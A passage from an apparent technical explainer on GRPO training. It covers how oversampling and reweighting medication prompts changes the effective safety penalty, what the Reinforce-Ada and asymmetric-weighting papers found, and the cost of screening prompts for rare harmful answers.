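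A developer might deliberately leave out the weights to make the policy more careful. With GRPO, medication prompts then count 127 times as much relative to the other prompts. If the ordinary spread is the same for every prompt, the effective penalty rises from 0.62 to about 78 where medication prompts compete with the others. Within a medication prompt, it stays at 0.62 because oversampling strengthens the push toward better ordinary answers by the same factor.

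Experiments in mathematics suggest that extra sampling of hard problems should be moderate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) compared sampling each problem in inverse proportion to its success rate with a milder scheme that combined extra sampling and larger gradient weights. Average reward per problem was similar, but the first scheme used too much of the sampling budget on hard problems and left too few answers for easier ones.

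A related strategy is to sample problems in proportion to their failure rates, which *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats as a change in the training objective. The weighting equivalent to this sampling performed worse than the paper's other options, which also gave weight to problems the model never solved.

Sampling by observed failure rate would not help with the medication prompt, because all 16 of its answers were clean, so its observed failure rate is zero. The developer has to find dangerous prompts another way, such as with the importance-sampling estimates by Angell and colleagues. At 500 answers per prompt, screening 1,000 candidates would take 500,000 answers, about as many as 244 training batches. Screening could also miss dangerous rewordings of the prompts it covers, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking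 rewording can change a prompt's harm rate by several orders of magnitude.
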